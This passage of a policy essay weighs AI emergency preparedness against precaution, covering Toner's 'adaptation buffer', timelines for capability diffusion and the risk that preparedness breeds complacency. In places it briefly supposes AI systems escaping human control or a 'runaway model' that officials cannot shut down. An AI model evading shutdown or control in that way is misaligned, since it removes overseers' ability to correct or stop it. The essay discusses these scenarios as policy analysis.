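In the worst scenarios, preparedness and precaution also begin to require the same tools. Mengesha and colleagues found only one group of capabilities that was needed solely in the existential scenarios: the ability to contain computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on. A government that could do this in an emergency could probably also enforce a pause. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" is much the same capacity.

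### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives a different reason for preparing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that a dangerous ability first appears in a few expensive models and then becomes much cheaper to reproduce. At first, governments need to watch only a few large computing clusters. A couple of years later, a similar model may run on a gaming computer, and keeping it from terrorists would require intrusive surveillance that probably wouldn't work.

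She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" because the best models show what criminals will soon be able to do while there is still time to prepare. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines against whole families of viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security. They could also lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of the most capable models or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

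The estimates of algorithmic progress used earlier for compute caps give a rough idea of how long the interval might be. A group that can afford a hundredth of the computing power the first developer needed would have to wait about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or two years if it falls tenfold. Two years is long enough to stockpile masks but probably too short to replace old software in every hospital and waterworks, so governments would have to start that work before any model had the ability.

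Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though weapons-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

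Toner's programme is only partly preparedness, because it includes screening DNA orders to prevent an attack as well as stockpiling masks in case one succeeds. She limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to AIs that escape human control, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, and she doubts that adaptation would be enough if several dangers arrived within a few years. Her argument is persuasive within those limits, but it should not reassure anyone about a superintelligence.

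### Whether readiness makes the danger acceptable

Some people worry that a government with an emergency plan will feel able to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Even a little complacency could cancel the plan's benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a partial AI emergency, which would cause a loss of 100 units, and a 1 percent chance of extinction, which counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 5 and 10 units. Preparedness that halves the damage from the partial emergency reduces its expected loss by 2.5 units. But if preparedness also makes officials relax, and the chance of extinction rises to 1.25 percent, the expected loss from extinction rises by 2.5 units and cancels the gain.

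There is little evidence so far on whether officials do relax. Dark Winter made its participants more alarmed, which suggests that rehearsing a disaster can have the opposite effect. Britain has also kept calling for prevention while it prepares. In October, Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. But neither man announced a halt, and such statements cost little compared with £115 million.

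The danger is probably greater when those who profit from a risk also prepare for its consequences. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a major incident, including public anger. Some of that planning may help the victims, but a company can also prepare to defend its reputation and keep operating, in which case the plan makes the company resilient rather than the public. Anderson's question about whose lives a measure protects is useful here because an outsider can ask it about each item in the plan.

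A government could reduce the temptation by treating a failed exercise as a reason to slow AI development as well as a reason to spend more on preparedness. For example, if an exercise showed that officials could not shut down a runaway model within three days, developers would have to delay the next more capable model until officials could do so.
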